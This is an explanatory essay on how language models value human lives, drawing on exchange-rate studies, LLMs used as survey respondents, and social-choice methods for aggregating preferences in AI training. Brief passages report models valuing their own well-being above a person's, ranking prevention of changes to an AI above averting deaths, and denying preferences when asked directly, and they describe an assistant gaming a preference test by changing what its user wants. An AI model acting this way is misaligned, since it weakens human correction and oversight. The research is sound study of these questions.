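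If the two slopes differ, the exchange rate changes with the number of lives. With a slope of 0.4 for Y instead of 0.5, one life in X equals about 7 in Y, but a hundred lives in X equal about 2,300 in Y, or 23 for each life in X. Mazeika and colleagues combined comparisons in both directions to get one number, and left out any group whose utilities fitted the curve badly.

### The ranking of nationalities

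Besides the ten-to-one rate between American and Japanese lives, Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o valued American lives well below Chinese ones, and Chinese lives below Pakistani ones. The forum post *frontier llm race sex exchange rates*, which reports an analysis by Arctotherium, gives a longer ranking from the same research, from most to least valued: Nigerians, Pakistanis, Indians, Brazilians, Chinese, Japanese, Italians, French, Germans, Britons and Americans. One Nigerian life counted for about 20 American ones. Arctotherium used a similar method to compare lives by race and sex, and found only one model that valued them roughly equally.

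GPT-4o generally values lives in poorer countries more than lives in richer ones. Economists who transfer a VSL between countries get the opposite order, so GPT-4o's ranking can't simply come from their figures.

Mazeika and colleagues also found that GPT-4o would trade about ten Christian lives for one atheist's, and that it valued its own well-being above a middle-class American's. They note that a model may deny such preferences if someone asks it directly.

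The researchers have good evidence that the answers aren't random. They tested 23 models on 500 outcomes of many kinds. In the largest models, fewer than 1 percent of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle, in which the model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*. GPT-4o's rankings also stayed much the same when the researchers translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors or buried the questions in software logs. But a model can answer consistently and still interpret a question differently than the researchers intended.

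### What the question meant

The prompts did not let the model rate two outcomes as equally good. When GPT-4o had no clear preference, it tended to answer "A", while Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". Mazeika and colleagues treat this as expressing indifference. They averaged the answers over both orders of the two outcomes, so that always answering "A" counts as an even split, and found that the fitted utilities then predicted other choices much better.

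*Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) tested the effect of letting a model decline to choose. GPT-4o consistently rated lives as equal across nationalities on a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint, but its ratings produced a ranking of nationalities on a four-point scale without one.

This weakens the claim that the model has a deep bias, but it doesn't fully explain the exchange rates. Someone who considers two people's lives equal might still lean slightly toward one when forced to pick, but that preference should stop mattering once the other option saves twice as many people. A rate of ten to one implies either a strong preference or very little attention to the numbers. The neutral answer is also the socially acceptable one, and GPT-4o may have learned to give it whenever a question is obviously about equality.

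A critic on an online forum reran the published code and raised a more damaging problem. A typical question offered a choice between 600 Christians and 500 Muslims saved from terminal illness, without stating that the other group would die. The model might therefore be judging which piece of news is better. The critic gave the example that a person being saved from malaria in Nigeria is good news, but in the United States it also means that somebody caught malaria there, which may signal an outbreak.

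So the critic rewrote the options to spell out who would die in each case:

| GPT-4o's exchange rate | Original wording | Wording that spells out the deaths |
|---|---|---|
| American lives equal to one Japanese life | 6.2 | 1.7 |
| Christian lives equal to one atheist's life | 5.9 | 1.4 |

Mantas Mazeika replied that the design was deliberate. The model was supposed to compare two states of the world, each relative to an assumed baseline, and the outcomes weren't meant to exclude each other. He wouldn't expect the same utilities from prompts that state the deaths, because those prompts describe different states of the world. He agreed that the paper should have been clearer about this. On malaria, he pointed out that the prompts mentioned only terminal illness, which occurs everywhere.

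He later argued that the prompts did imply a choice between the two groups, at least where they described people "who would otherwise die". The critic replied that the published chart seemed to come from a version without those words, and asked why spelling out the choice had shrunk the gaps so much if it was already clear.

The critic was right about the point that matters for policy. An official who allocates vaccines or ambulances decides who lives, so the reworded question is much closer to the official's problem, and the ten-to-one rate shouldn't be used to estimate what GPT-4o would do in such decisions. A rate of 1.7 would still be serious, because it matches the heaviest weight that NICE gives to severe illness, which can determine whether patients get a drug. The critic thought the 1.4 for religion might be too noisy to distinguish from equality.

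Mazeika also accepted in the discussion that models don't have a single utility function. He reported that letting a model reason before answering brought the exchange rates much closer to one.

### The same choice in five kinds of writing

People seldom ask a language model directly whose life matters more. The comparison is more likely to come up while the model is drafting an article or a report. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) tested whether the task changes the answer. They gave five models the same pairs of options, either with no context or as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The models ranged from a small version of Meta's Llama to Claude Sonnet 4.6, and each could reason briefly before choosing.

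The researchers collected more than 1.2 million choices. About half were about countries, with questions such as which has the more interesting culture. The rest were about 50 outcomes, including preventing one death or adding one year of life in each of seven world regions, as well as sums of money, animals saved and changes to AI systems.

The broad order of the 50 outcomes hardly changed. The rank correlation between two contexts averaged 0.96, where 1 means an identical order. This fits Mazeika and colleagues' finding that different models tend to rank saving a life above receiving money, and receiving money above owing it. The order within a category was much less stable. Human lives, animals and the model's own survival moved the most, while world events such as nuclear war moved the least. About 61 percent of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts.

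Trhlik and colleagues calculated exchange rates more simply than Mazeika and colleagues, by setting the utility of "no change" at zero and dividing one outcome's utility by another's. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. If averting one death in one region counted as much as averting 1.5 in another, a shift that large could lower the 1.5 to 0.6, so that lives in the second region counted for more.

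That figure covers every kind of pair, including cats and dollars, and compares the two most extreme of five contexts. Between two typical contexts, the rate changed by a factor of about 1.55. Some extreme cases exceed a factor of 100, but dividing by a utility near zero produces huge shifts, so the median is more informative.

For lives against money, changing the writing task shifted the value by a median factor of 1.89. By comparison, the Department of Transportation's VSL is about 1.3 times the EPA's. An agency that got a value of life from a language model could therefore nearly double it by asking for it in one writing task instead of another.

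Leaving out the context doesn't solve the problem, because the bare question used in earlier research gave the second most unusual rankings of the five contexts, after the Reddit post. Context also changed Claude Sonnet 4.6's answer to a question that matters for safety, whether to rank preventing changes to an AI above preventing one death in a given region. It did so for six of the seven regions in the school essay, for two in the video script, and for none in the other three contexts.

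The difference in tone between a news article and a Reddit post isn't a reason to count a death differently, even if people's values also vary with the setting. If a health ministry used one model for both its press releases and its planning documents, it could end up with two exchange rates between the same patients.

### Whether the preferences affect anything else

An exchange rate would matter less if models showed it only when asked. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether models' preferences affect how well they work. They first measured the preferences of seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. The fitted utilities correctly predicted about 94 percent of the choices held back from the fitting.

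Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, translations and reports on software failures for an imaginary competition. In the prompt, the researchers promised that if the model's entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, such as saving 1,000 people from a certain country. Each pair of entries included one written for an outcome in the top third of that model's own ranking and one written for an outcome in the bottom third. A panel of three other language models compared the entries without seeing the promises.

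| Difference between the two prompts | How often the first entry won |
|---|---|
| Promising a preferred outcome or a less preferred one | 51.2% |
| Urging the model to do its best or not | 76.8% |
| Calling the model "world-class" or merely "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Promising to fund something harmful or promising nothing | 40.5% |

The 51.2 percent is indistinguishable from chance. The other rows show that the models could write better or worse and that the judges could tell the difference. Urging the models to try harder improved their work in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task. Even with the prospect of saving 1,000 lives, the models did no better than with nothing at stake.

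Zhou and Ackerman conclude that these preferences don't work as incentives and so may not be a safety concern. Their experiment supports the first claim well for the models and tasks they tested, though they didn't test the most capable models of the time. It doesn't establish the second claim. A model that ranks patients for a hospital can do harm through its choices even if the ranking doesn't motivate it, and these models choose consistently between outcomes.

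Other evidence suggests that preferences do carry over to advice. Zhou and Ackerman describe work by Katarina Slama and colleagues (2026), who found that models' advice on donations followed their measured preferences, while the effects on task performance were mixed or absent. Earlier, Mazeika and colleagues asked models open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, and the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 percent of the time. A model's exchange rates are therefore more likely to affect its advice to a donor than its work on a student's essay.

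### Models as survey respondents

The prompts so far were about a model's own preferences. An economist could instead ask a model to answer as a person would, and use the answers in place of an expensive survey. *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works by giving the same choices to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and to about 2,900 Americans, whose answers were weighted to match the adult population.

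Each choice was between two stories of completed lives, a few paragraphs each. One sample story, which the researchers published but didn't use in the survey, is about Mia, a folk musician who toured with her brothers, never married, collected cowboy boots and died of meningitis. The researchers randomly varied the income, the age at death (between 60 and 90) and some other details, and asked, "Which life would you prefer for yourself?" People didn't have to think about tiny probabilities, which they handle badly in ordinary VSL surveys. Nobody had published the survey's results, so GPT-5.4 couldn't have copied them.

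GPT-5.4 predicted a stranger's choice between two stories better than another person's choice did. The correlation between two people who read the same pair was 0.22, which means they agreed 61 percent of the time, since each story was about equally likely to win. The correlation between GPT-5.4 and a person was 0.33 when the model answered directly and 0.36 when it reasoned first, or about 66 and 68 percent agreement.

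Part of the reason is that people are inconsistent. When respondents saw the same pair again about four weeks later, they picked the same story only 74 percent of the time. Abdel Haq and colleagues assume that each person answers from a settled preference on some occasions and at random on others. The share of random answers is then one minus the square root of the correlation between a person's two answers:

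1 − √0.489 = 0.301

People behaved as if they answered at random 30 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for GPT-5.4 without reasoning and 6 percent with reasoning.

### What happens to the other 20 percent

Random answers can't explain all the disagreement, because people agreed with themselves much more than with each other. After removing the noise, Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that, on average, 80 percent of people truly prefer one story in a pair and 20 percent prefer the other. They estimate that GPT-5.4 identified the majority's choice in 86 percent of pairs when it answered directly and in 92 percent when it reasoned first.

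Giving the majority's answer is a good way to predict a stranger's answer. If 80 percent of people prefer the first of two stories and everybody answers without error, two random people agree 68 percent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). A model that always picks the first story, and so never gives the minority's answer, agrees with a random person 80 percent of the time.

GPT-5.4 is therefore a poor substitute for a survey when the minority matters. Suppose 100 patients are offered a choice between a treatment that adds years and one that relieves pain, and 80 would choose the years while 20 would choose pain relief. A survey would find both groups, and the health service could offer both treatments. If GPT-5.4 had identified the majority and answered the question 100 times, it would pick pain relief only three or four times, through random error. The health service might then conclude that hardly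 anyone wanted pain relief.

A majority choice also leaves out how much people care, which willingness to pay is meant to capture. If the 80 patients would each pay $100 to get their preferred treatment instead of the other, and the 20 would each pay $1,000, the totals are $8,000 and $20,000. Cost-benefit analysis would favour the minority if the service could afford only one treatment. (Training that pools many people's preferences into one objective runs into the same problem.)

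Giving the model details about each respondent didn't help much. Abdel Haq and colleagues told GPT-5.4 each person's age, sex, marital status and number of children, then added their attitudes to money, risk, pain and long life. With all these details, the correlation rose from 0.33 to 0.36 for direct answers and fell from 0.36 to 0.33 for reasoned ones. The model's answers changed, but mostly not in ways that matched the respondent better.

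### The value of a longer life

The stories also let the researchers work out how people trade income against length of life. They estimated how much a longer life raised the chance that someone would choose a story, and divided this by the effect of a higher income. They did the same for GPT-5.4 and some older or smaller OpenAI models:

| Model | Correlation with a person's choice | Value of longevity compared with people's |
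|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, answering directly | 0.33 | 44% higher |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning first | 0.36 | 126% higher |
| o3 | 0.36 | 42% higher |
| o4 mini | 0.30 | 21% higher |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.33 | 31% lower |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.27 | 51% lower |
| GPT-4o | 0.28 | 5% lower |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.26 | 72% lower |

The 44 percent error could be due to chance, but the 126 percent error is too large for that. GPT-5.4 predicted choices best when it reasoned first, but it then gave the worst estimate of the value of longevity. GPT-4o was among the weaker predictors, yet its estimate for longevity was the closest. An analyst who picked a model because it predicted people's choices well could therefore still get a badly wrong price. If the 126 percent error carried over to a VSL, it would turn $10 million into $22.6 million.

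Abdel Haq and colleagues suggest that reasoning leads the model to give more weight to whatever stands out in a story, which helps it predict the winner. Weighing a few more years against a somewhat higher income may depend more on intuition. Reasoning had the opposite effect in Mazeika's tests, where it brought exchange rates between groups of people closer to one. Perhaps reasoning leads a model to apply the rule that nationality is a bad reason to value a life less, but no equally obvious rule determines how much income a year of life is worth.

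GPT-5.4 did well on the rest of what the stories contained, such as family, work and friendships. It valued the 28 basic stories much as people did, especially when it answered directly.

### Old survey problems in a new respondent

GPT-5.4 answers more consistently than a person and doesn't tire, but it shares some of the faults of human respondents and exaggerates at least one. People slightly favoured whichever story came first. When GPT-5.4 answered directly, it favoured the second story, and the effect was about five times as strong. Researchers can correct for this by showing each pair in both orders, as Mazeika and colleagues did.

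Other faults are harder to detect. People who don't have to pay tend to exaggerate what they would pay, and a model that imitates them may learn to do the same. Comparing its answers with a survey wouldn't reveal the error, because the survey answers contain the same exaggeration. Abdel Haq and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet be certain whether the models recover people's preferences or reproduce their biases. They recommend using language models to complement surveys, for instance to find out cheaply which questions are worth asking people.

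They also suggest using models for people whom researchers can't easily survey, such as communities without internet access. A substitute would be most useful there but also hardest to check, since their evidence comes only from American adults. Formulas from richer countries had predicted a lower VSL for Ghana and Kenya than IDinsight found when it interviewed people there. A language model might have repeated that prediction, because few of the people IDinsight interviewed wrote the text such models learn from.

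## Building a welfare objective from many people's preferences

A donor who has IDinsight's interviews from Ghana and Kenya still has to combine many people's answers into one objective, and so does anyone who builds an AI system to act on people's preferences. The choice of objective can decide who lives even when nobody disputes the facts. Suppose a health ministry can afford only one of four programmes, which all cost the same (the figures are invented):

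| Programme | Deaths averted | Years left to each person | Health score | VSL | Future earnings of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: high earners | 10 | 40 | 1 | $20 million | $4 million |
| B: older people | 15 | 10 | 0.9 | $8 million | none |
| C: disabled people | 13 | 40 | 0.6 | $8 million | $0.8 million |
| D: low earners | 12 | 40 | 1 | $5 million | $1 million |

Multiplying out the columns gives a total for each metric:

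| Programme | Earnings | Willingness to pay | Lives | Life-years | QALYs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $40 million | $200 million | 10 | 400 | 400 |
| B | $0 | $120 million | 15 | 150 | 135 |
| C | $10.4 million | $104 million | 13 | 520 | 312 |
| D | $12 million | $60 million | 12 | 480 | 480 |

Option A ranks first by earnings and by willingness to pay, B by lives, C by life-years and D by QALYs. Better data wouldn't settle which option is best, because the metrics count different things.

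### Why the winner takes everything

Suppose the ministry can also split its money, so that half the cost of a programme averts half the deaths. The QALY total is then a weighted average of the four totals in the last column, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. A system that maximizes QALYs therefore spends the whole budget on D, an outcome economists call a corner solution.

This happens however small the winner's lead is. C overtakes D once the disabled people's health score passes 480 ÷ 520, or about 0.923. If researchers revised that score from 0.92 to 0.93, the entire budget would move from the low earners to the disabled people. Scores for the same state of health easily differ by more than 0.01 depending on the scoring method.

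To spread the money, the ministry has to change the objective or add a constraint. It could guarantee each group a minimum share. It could also give diminishing credit, by taking the square root or the logarithm of each group's QALYs before adding them up:

| Rule | A | B | C | D | Total QALYs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximize QALYs | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 480 |
| The same, with at least 10% for each group | 10% | 10% | 10% | 70% | 421 |
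| Add square roots | 30% | 10% | 24% | 36% | 381 |
| Add logarithms | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 332 |

With logarithms, the health scores no longer affect the split, because each one only adds a constant to its group's term. There is then no need to settle whether 0.6 is the right score. But B also gets as much money as D, even though the same money buys less than a third as many QALYs in B.

### Harsanyi's theorem

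The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for a plain weighted sum in 1955, and AI researchers still rely on it, as Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, explain. Suppose each person ranks gambles by expected utility, the AI system does too, and everyone agrees about the probabilities. Suppose also that whenever everybody prefers one gamble to another, the system prefers it as well. Then the system's utility for an outcome *x* must be

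U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

where Uᵢ is person *i*'s utility and the weights don't depend on *x*.

For example, suppose one outcome gives Ann a utility of 1 and Ben 0, a second gives Ann 0 and Ben 1, and a third gives both 0.5. A coin toss between the first two gives each of them an expected utility of 0.5, the same as the third outcome, so both are indifferent between the toss and the third outcome. If the system must also rank them equally, its utility for the third outcome has to be halfway between its utilities for the other two. When the same condition applies to every possible mixture of outcomes, the system's utility must be a weighted sum of Ann's and Ben's.

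*Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) notes that Harsanyi's proof contained a mistake, which led others to publish new proofs. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves that a system that only slightly violates Harsanyi's unanimity condition must still come close to a weighted sum.

The theorem rules out preferring the third outcome for being more equal. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 to a related consequence. If two patients need the same kidney and count equally, then under the theorem giving it to the first is just as good as tossing a coin, although most people would call the coin toss fairer. Anyone who agrees with Diamond must reject the assumption that the system should rank gambles by expected utility.

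Harsanyi's conditions also don't determine whose utilities go into the sum. A ministry could satisfy all the conditions while leaving out foreigners or people not yet born. The conditions don't fix the scale of each person's utilities either. If an analyst multiplies all of Ben's utilities by ten, his choices stay the same, but he counts for ten times as much. Refusing to compare people doesn't solve the problem. As *Welfarist Control Design* (2026) recounts, Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule based only on people's rankings of three or more options can meet three modest conditions: respecting unanimous preferences, ignoring irrelevant options and having no dictator. In Harsanyi's theorem, the comparisons between people enter through the weights.

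Suppose Ann is rich, Ben is poor, and their town can build one of three things. The dollar figures are what each would pay for it, and for simplicity each person's utility is proportional to that amount:

| Project | Ann | Ben | Sum in dollars | Sum if each person's favourite counts as 1 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park | $1,000 | $20 | 1,020 | 1.20 | 20,000 |
| Clinic | $400 | $100 | 500 | 1.40 | 40,000 |
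| Bus service | $650 | $70 | 720 | 1.35 | 45,500 |

Each rule picks a different project. Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, show that all three kinds of rule amount to adding up utilities in a common unit and differ only in the unit. (Multiplying utilities gives the same ranking as adding their logarithms.) When people's preferences are varied enough, every other valid sum is a simple combination of these three. Choosing one still requires an economic or ethical argument that can't be derived from the preferences alone.

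Harsanyi argued for equal weights by imagining a person with an equal chance of being anyone. Rawls started from a similar thought experiment but wanted society to make its worst-off members as well off as possible. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) points out that Rawls's rule guards against extreme deprivation but ignores how welfare is distributed above the minimum.

### How training already adds people up

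Developers of language models rarely choose such weights openly, but their training methods imply some. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict which answer they will prefer. The developers then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The usual formula for the chance that someone prefers the first answer is

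P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the two answers' scores. The formula has no term for who is judging, so when people disagree, the scores have to be a compromise.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains that, under certain conditions, this compromise follows the Borda count, an 18th-century voting rule. An answer's Borda score is the chance that a random person prefers it to a random alternative. Suppose 60 of 100 people rank three answers in the order P, Q, R, and the other 40 rank them Q, R, P. P beats each of the others 60 percent of the time, so its score is 60 percent. Q beats P only 40 percent of the time but always beats R, so its score is 70 percent. Q therefore wins even though a majority prefers P, but P would win if R were removed from the comparisons.

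Q may well be a sensible compromise, but a person with a great deal at stake can only choose the same answer every time. The result also depends on who makes the comparisons. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that pooling the answers of an unrepresentative group of contractors doesn't yield society's preferences. *Differential Voting* (2026) shows that other training formulas reproduce other voting rules, so an engineer who changes the formula also changes how disagreements are resolved.

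*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that averaging treats disagreement as noise and suppresses minority views. It proposes fitting the model to each user instead, which makes sense for the tone of a chatbot's answers. Personalization can't help when one decision affects many people. If people disagree about which patient should get a kidney, the hospital still has to choose one.

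### Impact space and limits on harm

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, study shared decisions of this kind. They assume that each person judges an option by a weighted sum of its features. For a kidney, the features might include the years of life a patient would gain and the years the patient has already waited. They then describe a model by how much more of each feature it delivers, on average, than choosing by coin toss would, and call this list the model's impact. To find a person's welfare, they multiply each amount by the weight that person gives the feature and add up the results.

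In this framework, a model's parameters, even if there are billions, affect people's welfare only through the list, so a planner can search the possible lists directly. These lists form a solid shape with flat faces, and total welfare is highest at one of its corners. At that corner, the model chooses with certainty the side with the larger weighted total in every decision.

Suppose a model will face two kinds of decision equally often, each between a first and a second option. In the first kind, choosing the first option is worth 6 more to Ann and 4 less to Ben. In the second kind, it is worth 2 more to both. These are the results under three rules, measured against tossing a coin every time:

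| Rule | How often Ann wins the first kind of decision | Ann | Ben | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total | 100% | 2 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Largest total, with nobody worse off than under coin tosses | 75% | 1.25 | 0 | 1.25 |
| Pooled training | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The harm limit rules out the original corner of the shape, and the best remaining point requires the model to decide some cases by lottery. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a limit of this kind has the same effect as giving extra weight to whoever would otherwise fall below the floor. Here Ben's utilities would count one and a half times. A planner can always meet this particular floor by tossing coins. Floors can protect groups too, but a floor on a group's combined welfare still allows heavy losses for some members.

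The last row reflects another of their results. If the model meets the same mix of questions in use as in training, pooled training has the same effect on everyone's welfare as answering each question by copying the choice of a randomly picked person who labelled it. Ann and Ben, who always answer according to their preferences, therefore each win half of the decisions on which they disagree, regardless of how much each of them cares.

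Wojtowicz and colleagues used real data to measure how much is lost by following a randomly chosen person. In the kidney data, respondents chose between pairs of patients who differed in life-years to gain, years waiting, weekly working hours, obesity and elderly dependants. Following a random respondent lost 15.7 percent of the largest possible total. The loss was 41.8 percent in the trolley data, which came from Moral Machine, an online game in which players decide who dies in a car accident. People disagreed more about the trolley problems, splitting about 70 to 30 on the average decision, compared with 83 to 17 for kidneys.

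The trolley figure is less reliable. In a separate check, the fitted preferences correctly predicted only 60 percent of players' other choices, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The fitted preferences for kidneys correctly predicted 88 percent.

The researchers tested harm limits using 2,387 people's comparisons of chatbot answers. Without limits, some people did worse than if a coin toss had picked the answers, whether the model maximized total welfare or learned from the pooled comparisons. The limits kept everyone at or above the chosen floor, but average welfare dropped as the floor rose, and a small number of people accounted for most of that drop.

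These limits would protect the wrong people in a transplant system, because the kidney test measures the welfare of the respondents, who said which patient should get the organ. A floor would shield respondents from decisions they dislike, but the system could still pass over the same kind of patient every time. The respondents also knew the patients' working hours. If they favoured people who work more, maximizing the respondents' satisfaction would bring back part of the human capital method.

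### Whether preferences are the right target

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that what people want for themselves can differ from what they think best overall, and that both can differ from what they tell a researcher. Most users might enjoy a model that writes copyrighted stories, but that doesn't settle whether the model should write them. Giving every rater equal weight is also risky when they are judging whether an answer is harmful. If most raters don't notice an insult to a minority, a model trained on their ratings may learn to repeat it.

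Their deeper objection is that people build their preferences out of values and reasons, often while being asked about them, and may have no common scale for comparing all their values. They also think that no single system could compute humanity's combined preferences, and that companies and governments with interests of their own would not build an impartial one. They propose instead that people negotiate standards for each role an AI system fills, just as drivers have rules of the road. Those standards could give some people a veto, or give priority to the people a decision affects most.

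In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) measured how common the approach is by reading 94 influential papers on aligning AI with human values. They judged that 79 percent didn't define values, 82 percent used preferences as a stand-in for them, 87 percent maximized some form of utility, and 91 percent didn't specify whose values they meant. Smart and colleagues gathered the papers by following citations of four well-known works, mostly about training on human feedback, so the sample was likely to contain a high share of preference-based papers. Their readers also agreed on whether a paper defined values for only about 75 percent of papers. The sampling less easily explains why so few papers specified whose values they meant, because work that starts from people's preferences has particular reason to specify which people.

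Defenders of preference-based objectives can accept much of this. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues agree that preferences carry information about values and can serve as proxies for them. A weighted objective can also include their proposals. For example, if each of the four groups could veto any plan that gave it nothing, the result would be a floor like the 10 percent one. Negotiated standards still leave trade-offs to make. A ministry that followed a rule to treat patients as equals would still have to choose between B, C and D.

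Without data on people's preferences, officials and donors tend to use their own, as GiveWell's staff did before the survey in Ghana and Kenya. Wojtowicz and colleagues argue that whoever sets the weights and floors gains a lot of power, but that in pooled training the choice of labellers already sets undisclosed weights.

This defence works well for a system with a narrow job, such as dividing one budget among known programmes, but it is weaker for an assistant that talks with the same person for years. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that a test of whether a system satisfies expressed preferences does not distinguish a system that respects people from one that changes what they want. For example, an assistant could score very well on this test by persuading its user to want less.

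### What each remedy costs

The four programmes show what each of the main remedies would give up:

| Remedy | Choice | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| The same value for every life | B | 370 life-years compared with C |
| Distributional weights | D | 3 lives compared with B |
| A floor of 10 percent for each group | 70 percent to D | 59 QALYs compared with D alone |
| Several totals shown to an official | B, C or D | The official's time, and perhaps consistency |
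| Public deliberation | Whatever people agree on | Possibly years of delay |

The second row multiplies each programme's willingness to pay by a weight that depends on income. It assumes the high earners have twice the median income, the low earners half, and everyone else the median. The ministry chooses A if the weight's exponent is below about 0.74, B if it is between there and 1, and D if it is above 1. The White House's exponent of 1.4 and the British Treasury's 1.3 both lead to D, but there is little evidence for any exact value.

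If only health counts, an official who sees several totals can rule out A at once, because D saves more lives, life-years and QALYs for the same money. The other three form an efficient frontier, like that of RAND's bombing plans. An official can also weigh things that the totals leave out, but not for thousands of patients a day. Such unwritten judgments can also be wrong, as were some of the changes that Oregon's commissioners made to their list by hand.

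Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) write in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* that principles for AI assistants best come from "fair deliberation at the societal level". American kidney patients got something like that deliberation, but only after years of argument. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that developers could save time by using norms that people would agree to if they negotiated. The developers would then be the ones guessing what people would agree to, and people who would have objected may never get the chance.

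The remedies also work together. A legislature could debate the floor once, knowing that a 10 percent floor for each group loses 59 QALYs per budget, and let software optimize within it. The legislature would still have to decide which groups get a floor. To give patients under 45 a floor, the designers of the British liver score would have had to list them as a group at risk years before most of those patients knew that a formula ranked them.
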